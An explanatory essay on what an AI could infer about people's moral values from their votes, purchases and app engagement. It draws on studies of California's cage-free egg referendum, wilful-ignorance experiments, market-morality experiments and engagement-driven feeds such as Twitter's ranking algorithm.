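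An AI that learned only from votes would make the opposite mistake. It might order cage-free eggs for all 62 yes voters, although 47 of them don't want to pay $1.37 extra for a carton if no one else changes what they buy.

Woolley estimated how much of the value sales don't reflect, using the vote and egg prices in 19,061 precincts, the small districts for which California reports its results. Based on sales alone, the median value of the cage-free label was 11 cents a dozen. An AI that multiplied this by the 25 dozen eggs an average person eats in a year would value the ban at less than $3 a year. When Woolley added the votes, the median voter's total was about $20 a year, including about $17 for the change in how other people's eggs are produced.

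That figure is also a reason not to take the simple model too literally. If 30 million other people buy caged eggs, the model implies that a shopper with a λ of 50 cents would value the ban at $15 million every time they all go shopping, and nobody would pay that. People's concern for hens can't keep growing in proportion to the number of cartons. The model also implies that the price of eggs should hardly affect votes in a state as large as California. But Woolley found that among buyers of caged eggs, each extra dollar a year that the ban would cost them reduced support by about 1.6 percentage points.

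The public-good explanation doesn't need such extreme assumptions. It works as long as the whole ban is worth more to a voter than it costs her, and her own carton is worth less to her than it costs.

However, Woolley's estimates depend on a correction. A simple comparison of precincts showed no effect of cost on votes, possibly because places with expensive cage-free eggs also have more people who care about how food is produced. To correct for this, Woolley used price differences caused by how heavily supermarket chains stocked cage-free eggs in their other stores. The correction may not work if chains stock more cage-free eggs in regions where voters are more sympathetic to hens. Woolley's model also implies that 64% of Californians would gain from the ban, close to the 63% who voted for it by Woolley's count. This is weak support, because Woolley had fitted the model to the same votes.

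### The test on California's precincts

Vukina and colleagues tested their model on 18,837 precincts, matching each precinct's vote on Proposition 12 with egg sales and prices in nearby shops. The model predicts a larger vote-buy gap where the price premium for cage-free eggs is larger. It predicts a smaller gap where more people are indifferent to hens, and where the upper limit h is higher, so that people who care vary more in how much they care.

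Nobody has data on how much the people in each precinct care about hens, so the researchers used the share of voters registered with right-leaning parties as a proxy for r, and measures of how much incomes or education varied as proxies for h.

Party registration had by far the largest effect. The vote-buy gap was 11 percentage points lower in precincts where the right-leaning share was one standard deviation (19 points) higher. The paper's text gives this as 0.11 percentage points, but both variables are fractions, so 0.11 means 11 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in the price difference raised the gap by only about 1 point.

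Most of the results have the signs that the model predicts, but many rival theories predict the same signs. Fewer people buy cage-free eggs where the eggs cost more, and fewer people vote for animal welfare laws where more voters are Republicans. Both facts would affect the gap between votes and purchases in the same way even if every yes voter were a hypocrite.

One result may even count against the model, which predicts a smaller gap where people differ more. Vukina and colleagues use an index of education that is high when people in a precinct have similar levels of education. If the index is a good proxy for how similar people are, a higher score should go with a larger gap. They found that it went with a smaller one, but describe this as the expected result.

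The price effect is also uncertain. Shops may set prices to suit local tastes, and when the researchers tried to correct for this, the effect was no longer statistically significant in one of the two versions. They put little trust in the corrected estimates because the variables they used for the correction failed a statistical test.

The most distinctive prediction is that the gap grows with the number of people a ban covers. Vukina and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't test this, because every precinct voted on the same statewide ban.

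### An experiment with cookies

An experimenter can directly change how many people a choice applies to. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) offered participants a choice of snacks for real money. They could buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, or nothing. Then they voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for everyone in their group. If the ban passed, they had to choose again from the remaining options.

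In the basic version, about 80% of people who had chosen the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it. So differences between the people voting and the people shopping can't fully explain the gap between votes and purchases.

Lusk explains in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that the groups had roughly five or fifty members. Based on the numbers fitted to California, about 50% of a group should vote for a ban if three other people buy caged eggs, and about 60% should if thirty others do. But the gap between how people voted and what they bought was actually larger in the small groups.

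The experiment found some support for the idea that shoppers don't know what they are buying. This was also the most common explanation in Lusk's *Why don't people vote like they shop*, where 27% of respondents mentioned it and 14% mentioned price. But even when the experiment's participants had clear information about the eggs in each cookie, the share who voted for the ban was 15 to 20 points higher than the market share of the cage-free snacks. Vukina and colleagues report that the experiment also found some support for conformity, where people vote for a ban partly because they see others supporting it. In two other laboratory experiments on voting, Morton and Tyran likewise found that a significant minority followed the crowd.

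*Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, a thesis on the cookie experiment, reports that the data did not strongly support any of these explanations.

The group-size result is a problem for the public-good explanation because it is the only evidence here that directly tests the model's most distinctive prediction. But it may not apply to a statewide ban. Banning a cookie for fifty people spares very few hens, and none if the cookies are already baked, so a participant who wanted to help hens would have had little reason to care about the size of her group.

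But then she would also have had little reason to vote for the ban, and most people voted for it. Something other than the expected benefit to hens must have influenced many of them, and it could have influenced Californians too. Perhaps they thought caged eggs shouldn't be on sale, or enjoyed voting for the kinder option.

After a ban, between 22% and 43% of participants who had previously bought a cookie bought nothing, depending on the version of the experiment. Eggs are harder to give up than a cookie because they have few good substitutes, so a similar share of Californians wouldn't necessarily stop buying them.

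### Votes that cost almost nothing

A sceptic could object that voting yes, like answering a survey, costs the voter almost nothing. At an extra $1.37 a dozen, the ban would cost someone who eats 25 dozen eggs a year about $34. But her vote causes that cost only if it decides the referendum. If the chance of that is one in a million (an invented figure), the expected cost of voting yes is about three thousandths of a cent.

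The expected benefit to hens shrinks by the same factor as the voter's expected cost, so a voter who cared only about the consequences would still vote the same way. But if she gets even a cent's worth of satisfaction from taking the hens' side, that satisfaction will far outweigh her expected cost. Economists call this expressive voting. On this view, people vote for the ban because it feels good, and they might vote differently if their own vote decided the outcome.

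Expressive voting should be more common in large groups, where each vote matters less. The cookie experiment therefore counts against this explanation as much as against the public-good one. Morton and Tyran also found that the share of people who voted ethically was unrelated to the size of the electorate.

The effect of prices on votes is further evidence. Meya, Poutvaara and Schwager (2017), in *Pocketbook Voting, Social Preferences, and Expressive Motives in Referenda*, argue that people whose own costs influence their votes either think they have a real chance of affecting the result or aren't voting expressively. If Woolley is right that support for Proposition 12 fell where it would cost people more, the vote wasn't purely expressive. It could still have been partly expressive, and Woolley accepts that the $17 would then be an upper limit on what voters would pay for the change in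 other people's eggs.

Woolley also argues that voting takes time and effort, unlike ticking a box in a survey. This is true of going to the polls, but someone already filling in a ballot can answer one more question with almost no extra effort. About 95% of those who voted for governor also voted on Proposition 12.

Voters at least had good reason to expect higher prices. The official guide that the state sent to every registered voter had a section headed "Consumer Prices Likely to Increase". Voters had also lived under Proposition 2 since 2015, and Malone and Lusk estimate that it had raised the price of eggs by between 48 cents and $1.08 a dozen. Some people may have blamed the 2015 bird flu outbreak instead, but anyone who disliked paying more for the sake of hens could have voted no in 2018.

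A later survey suggests that support has lasted. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* covers 3,000 egg buyers in California, Massachusetts and Nevada, which had all banned caged eggs. Almost a third said that no saving would persuade them to vote for repeal. The Californians who would consider it wanted to save $1.34 a dozen on average, which is close to the price difference in 2018. The vote was hypothetical, so the answers had even less consequence for the people giving them than a real vote would.

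Even a purely expressive vote can be evidence of a moral value. Ballots are secret, so nobody votes yes to impress an interviewer, and someone who enjoys taking the hens' side presumably thinks it is the right side. An AI could reasonably infer from her vote that she disapproves of cages, but not how much she would pay to get rid of them.

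## Price, convenience, ignorance and habit as rival explanations

Californians have voted on hen cages about once a decade, but they buy eggs all year round, so an AI that learns from behaviour will have to rely mainly on purchases. Purchases can have many causes besides moral values. A confound is any cause, other than the value an observer is trying to infer, that would produce the same choice. Confounds can hide values that people hold or make people seem to hold values that they don't. An AI can correct for some confounds by collecting data on more purchases, but most require a different kind of evidence.

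### Income and price

An extra dollar matters more to someone with little to spend, so two shoppers who care equally about hens may buy different eggs. Suppose two shoppers each think better conditions for hens are worth about 1% of their weekly food budget, and losing that 1% would bother them equally. One has $200 a week and would pay up to $2 extra for cage-free eggs, while the other has $40 and would pay up to 40 cents. (These numbers are invented.) At California's 2018 premium of $1.37, only the first buys cage-free eggs. Watching them shop at more prices would make an AI more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the first shopper cares five times as much as the second.

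Knowing shoppers' budgets would help the AI judge whether price explains a choice, but it would still have to assume how much a dollar matters to each of them. The other things they buy may be a better guide. A shopper who buys the cheapest version of everything is probably short of money, while one who buys good wine and the cheapest eggs has chosen to save money on eggs.

Price matters to egg buyers. In *Do Consumers Really Know What Cage-Free Is and What It Entails?* (2023), Caputo, Staples and colleagues asked 961 Americans to pick the three most important and three least important of 13 egg features. Nearly 60% put price in their top three. Animal welfare ranked sixth overall, and more people put it in their bottom three than in their top three.

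Price can also make people look more ethical than they are, because the ethical option is sometimes cheaper. In the student canteens of the University of Bonn, the vegetarian dish usually costs less than the meat dish. In *The Effectiveness of Carbon Labels*, Schulze-Tilling (2025) analysed about 381,000 purchases there and found that the share of students choosing meat was 2 percentage points lower when the price gap was €0.10 wider. A student who chooses the vegetarian dish to save money leaves the same purchase record as one who chooses it for the climate.

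Schulze-Tilling adjusted this figure for how appealing each dish was, because more expensive dishes tend to be nicer. Without it, the estimated effect of price was about a sixth of the size. An AI that left out the adjustment would infer that students hardly noticed prices, and might attribute many of their cheap vegetarian lunches to principle. The estimate is still a correlation, but the canteens paired the same meat dish with cheap vegetarian dishes on some days and more expensive ones on others, more or less at random.

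### Availability and defaults

The menu also affects what people eat. When the Bonn canteens offered a second vegetarian dish, customers were about 2 points less likely to eat meat, and when they offered a second meat dish, customers were about 2 points more likely to. These figures are by-products of an analysis of carbon labels, and they changed somewhat when Schulze-Tilling looked only at regular customers. Still, it seems unlikely that customers' views on meat changed with the menu.

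Convenience also varies between places. Schulze-Tilling points out that a student who wants to switch to the vegetarian dish only has to walk to another counter. In a supermarket, she would have to think of a different recipe and perhaps put back some of the items in her basket. She could therefore look greener at lunch than in her weekly shop, even though her concern for the climate is the same in both.

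Another influence is the default, which is what people get if they do nothing. In a 2014 experiment, Zachary Grossman let participants find out for free how their choice would affect someone else. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that many more stayed ignorant when ignorance was the default than when they had to choose whether to find out, and that the fewest stayed ignorant when the default was to see the information.

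Defaults are a particular problem for an AI shopping assistant, because it may set them itself. Suppose half of its customers accept whatever eggs it has put in the basket, and 40% of the others choose cage-free (invented numbers again). Then 20% of orders will be for cage-free eggs if the assistant starts with caged eggs, and 70% if it starts with cage-free eggs. Either way, the orders seem to confirm the assistant's first guess about what customers prefer, and more orders would not correct it. Varying the default at random or making customers choose would.

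### Ignorance and inattention

A shopper may not know that a purchase conflicts with her values. Caputo and colleagues asked people for the first word that came to mind when they heard "conventional eggs" or "caged eggs". Both terms refer to the same kind of farming, but people often associated "conventional eggs" with words like "normal" and "traditional", and "caged eggs" with "cruel" and "inhumane".

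More than half of these egg buyers also thought that cage-free farming was better for the environment. The studies that Caputo and colleagues cite found that it was worse, because cage-free farms need more land and resources. Someone who buys cage-free eggs to help the environment is acting on a moral value, but an AI would probably attribute her choice to a different one, concern for hens. Given her real reason, it might have to recommend eggs from caged hens instead.

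Asking shoppers a few questions could reveal these beliefs, but collecting more receipts wouldn't. Beliefs are only part of the problem, because people can know a fact and not think of it while choosing.

Schulze-Tilling designed an experiment to separate the two. First, 444 participants stated the most they would pay to have each of four canteen meals instead of a cheese sandwich, knowing that one of their choices would determine what they ate that day. They then guessed the carbon footprints of ten meals. On average, they underestimated the highest footprints and overestimated the lowest. For example, the trend in their guesses implies an estimate of about 2.1 kg for a meal that causes 3 kg of emissions. Finally, some participants priced the four meals again without any new information, and others with carbon labels.

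People were willing to pay about €0.08 less for high-emission meals after guessing the meals' footprints, even without learning the answers. Labels reduced the amount by a further €0.10. People who had overestimated a meal's emissions were, on average, willing to pay less for it once they saw the label. If labels worked only by correcting beliefs, these people should have been willing to pay more.

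Schulze-Tilling fits a model to these results in which the perceived value of a meal is:

v − p − θγe

Here v is how much the student would enjoy the meal, p is its price and e is the emissions she thinks it causes, in kilograms. The number γ is the guilt she feels per kilogram, in euros, and θ is her attention to emissions, from 0 to 1. The estimates are €0.12 for γ and, without labels, 0.16 for θ. According to the model, attention alone would have produced 79% of the labels' emission savings, and correct beliefs alone 11%. The gap is smaller in the simple averages, so the exact split depends on the model.

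Students' choices of unlabelled lunches depend on their concern about emissions, γ, only through its product with their attention to emissions, θ. That product is about €0.02, so an AI that learned from these choices would estimate students' concern at 2 cents a kilogram, a sixth of the figure for students who are thinking about emissions. More unlabelled lunches wouldn't help, because low concern and low attention have the same effect on the choices. The estimate of θ is also not statistically distinguishable from zero, and if θ is zero, the choices contain no evidence of students' concern.

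The higher figure may not be the right one. Schulze-Tilling assumes that students' true preferences are the ones they have when paying full attention, which is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. But there is some evidence that students would agree. About 44% of participants in her experiments were willing to pay to see the labels when making their last few choices, and only about 5% would have paid to avoid them.

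When she put the labels up in a real canteen for seven weeks, emissions fell by about 4%. The University of Hamburg's canteen study found no such effect, so people may not always notice labels.

### Wilful ignorance

Some people don't know how farmers treat animals because they would rather not know. *Willful Ignorance* (Lusk, 2017) describes a survey of 1,000 people in Oklahoma in which about a third admitted they didn't want to know about pork production. Given a choice between seeing a photograph of the housing for pregnant hogs and a blank screen, a third chose the blank screen.

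Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang published the standard test of whether people avoid learning how their choices affect others in 2007. Participants choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a later paper on such experiments, reports that 74% chose the equal split when they knew both people's payoffs. Another group knew only their own. The stranger's payoffs were either the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, taking $6 was better for both people. Participants could click a button to find out, for free, but 44% didn't.

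These people had what Dana and colleagues call "moral wiggle room", since they could take the $6 and tell themselves that it might not have hurt anyone. In the first group, 26% were selfish. If the second group was similar, selfish people account for at most 26 of the 44 in every hundred who stayed ignorant. At least 18 of those 44, or about 40%, would have given up the dollar if they had known the facts.

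Many later experiments have found the same behaviour. Grossman and Hua counted 1,492 people who stayed ignorant out of 3,332 in 14 studies, or 45%, though the rate in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had. People made the altruistic choice 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when experimenters gave it to them.

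In 2005, the marketing researchers Kristine Ehrich and Julie Irwin found something similar in shopping. *Willful ignorance*, the dissertation behind their paper, compares how often people asked for ethical information about products with how much they used it when they had it. People who cared about an issue were especially likely to avoid information about it, apparently because they didn't want to get angry.

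Some of these results are less convincing than others. *Good Intentions* (Reczek, Irwin and Zane, 2022) describes a study in which 147 students could look up two of four facts about some jeans. When one of the facts was whether the company used child labour, most students didn't look at it. But half would have missed it if they had chosen at random, and someone buying jeans has good reason to want to know the style and the price.

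People may also forget what they would rather not know. In another study that Reczek and colleagues describe, 236 students memorised which brands of desk used wood from endangered rainforests and which used sustainable wood. Fifteen minutes later, they correctly recalled the type of wood for 60% of the sustainable desks but only 45% of the others. An AI therefore couldn't assume that a shopper who had once read about a product's origins remembered them when she bought it.

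### Whether avoidance shows that a person cares

When people avoid information about farms, an AI could attribute the avoidance either to indifference or to concern about what they would learn.

An experiment by Raphael Epperson and Andreas Gerster helps to distinguish these explanations. Epperson (2021), in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, describes an early version with 330 students in Germany. Everyone first watched a film about the German central bank. They then stated how much they would pay, or would have to receive, to watch a film about intensive pig farming instead of seeing the central bank film again. When both films were free, about 30% chose the central bank film. An offer of €0.50 to watch the pig farming film halved that share, so about 15% gave up the money and chose the central bank film.

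Someone indifferent to pigs would have little reason to avoid the pig film. Epperson and Gerster also drew the price at random, so they could show the film to some students who would have preferred to avoid it. Students who saw it were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose a voucher for a meal with meat. The early version of the study found only signs that reluctant viewers changed their choices more than others did. *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, the version published in 2026, reports that people who preferred to avoid the evidence were particularly responsive to it.

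People who pay to avoid footage of farm animals might just be squeamish, since plenty of people would also pay to avoid a film of a knee operation. *Unpalatable truths*, a set of British and American studies, makes this less likely. It found that people who were more committed to eating meat were quicker to close pop-ups about the minds of farm animals, which needn't be gruesome, but treated information about the minds of pets largely as everyone else did. They seem to have avoided only information that might have put them off eating meat.

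Sen distinguishes sympathy, in which others' suffering upsets you, from commitment, in which you object to it whether or not it upsets you. If thinking about farmed pigs upsets you, you can feel better by helping them or by not thinking about them, and not thinking about them is easier. But if you object to how farmers treat pigs, avoiding information about it does nothing to address your objection. Avoidance is therefore evidence of sympathy, but it also suggests that a person lacks a strong commitment.

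However, some people who avoid information do seem to have a moral standard. *You Oughta Know*, a philosophy paper, discusses people who suspect that they are acting wrongly and avoid finding out more, which it attributes to a wish to keep plausible deniability and a good opinion of themselves. They need an excuse only because they would otherwise have to judge themselves by a standard they accept. So avoiding information can show that someone holds a value but gives it little weight.

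Not all ignorance is deliberate, though. In the experiment by Dana and colleagues, ignorance was the default, and Grossman and Hua accept that inattention may explain a sizable share of such cases. But they also report that people readily click the button to reveal information when ignorance would no longer give them an excuse to be selfish, which inattention alone doesn't explain. *When do people exploit moral wiggle room?* tested carbon offsets in a laboratory market and found no strategic avoidance of information when it was free, and only some when it had a small cost.

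An observer can't use receipts alone to distinguish people who avoid information from those who don't care or never had the chance to find out. To tell them apart, the observer would have to show the information to a random selection of people, including some who would rather not see it, as Epperson and Gerster did.

### Habit

Much of what people buy is what they bought last time. In *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption*, May and Kumar (2022) point out that people can accept the ethical arguments against factory farming without changing what they eat, and attribute this partly to weakness of will.

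After students saw the pig film, their purchases of meat in university canteens fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. Most of this drop came from the first few days, and the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero about a week after the experiment. An AI that looked only at the first few days would conclude that the students cared about pigs, but it would conclude the opposite if it looked a fortnight later. Old habits may have returned, the students may have stopped thinking about the film, or they may have been briefly upset without ever forming a lasting view.

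Students saw Schulze-Tilling's carbon labels every time they bought lunch, and the labels continued to work for all seven weeks. The effect was about as large in the three weeks after she removed them, which is some evidence that better habits can also last for a while after their cause is gone.

If a shopper changes her mind but keeps her routine, her receipts will reflect values she no longer holds. A longer record makes this worse, because it gives more weight to the past. An AI could learn more from the weeks when something interrupts the routine, such as when she moves to a new town or her usual brand disappears, because she then has to choose again. Compulsive use is a more serious version of the same problem, and it is a bigger problem with apps than with groceries such as eggs.

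### Responsibility shared with others

People may also act less ethically in markets because several people share responsibility for the outcome. In the best-known experiment on this, Falk and Szech (*Morals and Markets*, 2013) had people in Bonn choose between €10 and saving the life of a laboratory mouse. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have died, and the experimenters bought and cared for those that participants saved. When people decided alone, 46% took the money. In a market where a buyer and a seller could share €20 by letting a mouse die, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm* reports that the figure was 76% in a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers.

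Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. If so, purchases would systematically understate people's values, and this bias would affect almost everything an AI could learn from shopping data.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, think the experiment supports the opposite conclusion. Shoppers rarely bargain. They see a price and decide whether to pay it, as when choosing between ordinary and fair trade chocolate. On this view, the people who decided alone were in the normal market, and they behaved better. Breyer and Weimann also observe that almost the same share of mice died in both versions, 45.9% and 47.7%, since a mouse in the bargaining version died only if two people agreed on a price.

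A further problem is that people decided once when alone but ten times in the market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied the two things separately. Their participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but then the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. Here is the share who were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

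| | One round | Ten rounds, counting each person's lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bargaining made no clear difference, but repetition did. Part of the reason is that the lowest of ten prices is likely to be lower than a single price. About 40% of the people who made ten decisions alone never changed their price, and they were no more willing to give up the donation than people who decided once. Among the others, 89.5% would have taken 10 francs or less in their least generous round, but only 42.1% would have in their most generous round. Based on each person's median price over ten rounds, about 57% would have taken 10 francs or less, with or without bargaining, so repetition still had some effect.

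A shopper with a 10% chance of buying caged eggs in any given week has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten weeks. An AI that treated her worst purchase as her real standard would tend to lower its estimate of that standard the longer it observed her, even if her habits stayed the same.

Bartling and colleagues accept that markets sometimes erode values, and cite as evidence a 2015 experiment by Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao in which sellers could make a product cheaply by harming a third party or pay more to make a harmless one. Many Swiss buyers were willing to pay more for the harmless product, even when sellers faced more competition. But buyers in both Switzerland and China showed less concern for the third party than people who made a comparable choice outside a market. Market purchases may therefore somewhat understate people's concern for others, though they still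 reflect some of it.

### The belief that one purchase makes no difference

A shopper may care a lot about hens and still think that buying a carton of cage-free eggs won't help any of them, because she doubts that it reduces the number of caged eggs at all. In the public-good model of the vote-buy gap, her carton does reduce that number, but the reduction isn't worth the extra cost to her.

Let λ again be the dollar value she places on avoiding a dozen caged eggs, and let q be the number of dozens she thinks farms will stop producing if she buys cage-free eggs once. She buys them if:

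λ × q > p₂ − p₁

If λ is $3 and she thinks q is 0.1, buying cage-free eggs is worth only 30 cents to her, so she won't pay $1.37 extra. An AI that assumed q was 1 would conclude that her λ was below $1.37. As with attention, her purchases depend only on a product of two numbers, so the AI couldn't separate her concern from her doubts by observing her choices at any series of prices. It would have to ask what she thinks her purchase achieves.

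The philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued that people who think q is small, as the shopper does, overlook thresholds. If a shop orders another case of 15 cartons each time it sells 15, the shopper's carton has a 1 in 15 chance of triggering an order for 15 cartons, so on average it still makes a difference of one carton. The philosopher Mark Budolfson replies that real supply chains contain a lot of waste and slack, so the chance that one purchase affects a farm can be far smaller than this. Thoughtful people can therefore disagree about q, and an AI shouldn't interpret a low estimate as an excuse.

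Others accept that purchases matter but think that preventing the harm is mainly someone else's job. Duke Today reports that Ewan Kingston, who favours such a "division of moral labor", blames many of the difficulties of ethical shopping on failures of regulation. Caputo and colleagues' survey fits this view fairly well. In it, 79% said they would support a pledge by the shop where they usually bought eggs to stop selling caged ones, even though 83% of respondents expected prices to rise if caged eggs disappeared. But they gave up nothing by supporting a pledge in a survey. Someone shows more clearly that she believes in dividing the labour if she does her own share of it, for instance by voting for the regulations she thinks should replace her efforts in the shop.

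### Moral licensing

Buying one ethical product may make people feel entitled to skip the next. Psychologists call this moral licensing, and it would make a shopper's individual purchases poor evidence of her values. If she buys fair trade coffee and then feels free to buy caged eggs, someone judging by the coffee alone would overestimate her general concern, and someone judging by the eggs alone would underestimate it. Duke Today quotes the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong on this possibility, but adds that a good deed can also motivate further ones.

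In a 2010 experiment, Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong found that students who had bought environmentally friendly products in a laboratory shop were more likely to cheat and steal afterwards than students who had bought ordinary ones. But in 2019 Jan Urban and colleagues failed to replicate the effect on cheating in three attempts. A 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies of moral licensing, by Irene Blanken and colleagues, found a small to medium effect on average. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott concluded that publication bias had inflated such estimates, since journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

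Bartling and colleagues suggest that licensing might explain why some people's prices varied over the ten rounds. That is possible, but random changes of mind could also make a person generous in one round and mean in another. Licensing predicts that worse choices follow better ones, and a person's highest and lowest prices alone don't show which came first.

An AI should probably not assume that moral licensing, in which one ethical purchase makes a shopper feel free to make a less ethical one, is common. It is also one of the few confounds that more receipts can help correct, because a long purchase history includes both kinds of purchase. The AI would still have to avoid treating each purchase as an independent decision.

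### Ethical products bought for other reasons

The confounds discussed so far mostly hide people's values from their purchase records. People also buy ethical products for reasons that have little to do with ethics. For example, some pay more for cage-free eggs because the eggs are brown.

For eggs, health is probably the most important of these reasons. In Caputo and colleagues' survey, 64% thought that eggs from more animal-friendly farms were healthier for people, and many associated the word "healthy" with cage-free eggs. Cage-free eggs and eggs from caged hens have nearly identical nutritional value. Respondents also ranked taste and safety just below price and well above animal welfare.

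Such beliefs make buying cage-free eggs weaker evidence of concern for hens. Among the invented shoppers from the first section, 25% of those who cared about hens and 5% of those who didn't bought cage-free eggs, a ratio of 5 to 1. If health concerns lead another 10% of each group to buy them, the figures become 35% and 15%, and the ratio falls to about 2.3 to 1. An observer who started at even odds should then be 70% confident that a buyer cares about hens, down from 83%.

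Other people's opinions matter too. In experiments that Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues published in 2010, thinking about status made people more likely to choose a green product over a more luxurious one when they imagined shopping in public, but not when they imagined shopping online at home.

University of Bonn's *Gentle nudges for increased animal welfare* (2026) describes a study of more than 850 people in a virtual supermarket. One poster said that more and more Germans were choosing better animal welfare, and another explained the welfare labels. Each poster increased purchases of products with higher welfare standards, and the two together had the largest effect. The first poster contained no information about animals, so some people who responded to it may just have wanted to do what others were doing. Others may have cared already and needed a reminder. The shopping was also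 hypothetical, so following the poster cost participants no money.

More sales of cage-free eggs won't show an AI whether buyers care about hens or believe the eggs are healthier, because people with either motive would buy the same carton. The AI would need data on purchases for which the motives conflict. For example, someone who pays extra for a cake made with cage-free eggs is less likely to be doing it for her health.

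### Errors and remedies

| Confound | Direction of error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Income and price | Hides values when the ethical option costs more, and exaggerates them when it costs less | Compare with the rest of the basket |
| Availability and defaults | Favours whatever the shop stocks or preselects | Record what was in stock, and vary the default at random |
| False beliefs | Hides a value or suggests the wrong one | Ask what the shopper believes |
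| Inattention | Hides values | Compare choices with and without a reminder |
| Wilful ignorance | Makes people who care a little look indifferent | Show the information to a random selection of people |
| Habit | Preserves values that the shopper has given up | Give more weight to choices after a break in routine |
| Shared responsibility | May hide values, but the evidence is mixed | Compare the same choice inside and outside a market |
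| Belief that one purchase makes no difference | Hides values | Ask what the shopper thinks her purchase achieves |
| Moral licensing | Exaggerates values in one purchase and hides them in the next | Look at many purchases together |
| Taste, health or status | Exaggerates values | Find purchases for which the motives conflict |

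## What clicks, time spent and subscriptions show

Apps and websites record far more choices than shops do. A shopper who eats 25 dozen eggs a year buys eggs perhaps 25 times, but she can make that many choices in ten minutes of scrolling through videos, and each one takes almost no money or effort. Tapping on a video about hens is weaker evidence of concern for them than buying expensive eggs, mainly because few people who don't care about hens would pay for those eggs, while anyone might tap on the video.

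A click may not mean someone liked what they saw. A woman who hates cages might watch footage of a cruel farm to the end because it makes her furious. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* describes a study that found "negative engagement", in which people clicked on links because they had trouble finding the information they wanted. A system that aimed for more clicks would have made their search harder.

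Usage also depends on the system that records it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) that in April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes, and used these predictions to decide what to show her. Twitter was therefore learning from choices among options it had selected itself.

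### A user with two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly finished. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Suppose an app shows her short videos. After each one, there is a probability p that the impulsive self wants another, in which case she watches the next video without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the videos. Otherwise, the reflective self decides. It gets something out of the videos at first, but after each one there is a probability 1 − q that it has had enough, and any further videos are worth nothing to it. Let v be the average value of a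 video she still wants, and W the value of what she could have done with the time instead. On average:

Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos she wanted, and the second covers those she watched after she'd had enough. If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

This example uses invented numbers, where v is 2 and W is 1. In the first three rows, q is 0.8, so she wants five videos.

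| Videos in the feed | Videos she wants | Extra videos on impulse | Total watched | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish (p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish (p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer (p = 0, q = 8/9) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

She watches nine videos in each of the last two rows but gets nine times as much value from those in the last row. A company that measured only session length would count both feeds as equal improvements on the first.

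If the company kept making the original feed more moreish, her sessions would grow to ten videos, at which point the app would be worth nothing to her. If the feed became any more moreish, she would quit "cold turkey". This can happen even when the company is trying to make her happy, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume, because it takes longer sessions as a sign of success.

More time spent can also mean more value. Some moreish videos are also better, and in the model engagement is a good guide as long as nothing is very moreish and everything is worth about the same. Engagement can also mislead when nobody acts on impulse, for example if a tutorial takes twenty minutes to explain something that could be explained in two.

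A company could learn more by asking people how they felt about a session and checking whether longer sessions made them happier. It could also suggest a break in the feed. People who still wanted the videos would mostly carry on, while those watching on impulse would have a chance to leave. The number of people who come back is useful too, because in this model the reflective self decides whether to open the app.

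The Boltzmann model would not correct for moreishness, because it treats mistakes as random, whereas impulse only makes people watch more videos. Kleinberg and colleagues correct for it by counting the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. This is another normative assumption, and though plausible, it doesn't make those preferences moral values, since the user may want to stop after five videos just because she has to get up early.

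### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

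Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's political tweets were much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations), more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and people felt worse about their political opponents after reading them.

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users only slightly preferred the algorithm's choice of tweets to the chronological timeline, and did not prefer its choice of political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's timeline. Judging by time spent would therefore overstate how much users preferred the algorithm's choices, especially of political tweets, which are probably the tweets that bear most on people's moral views.

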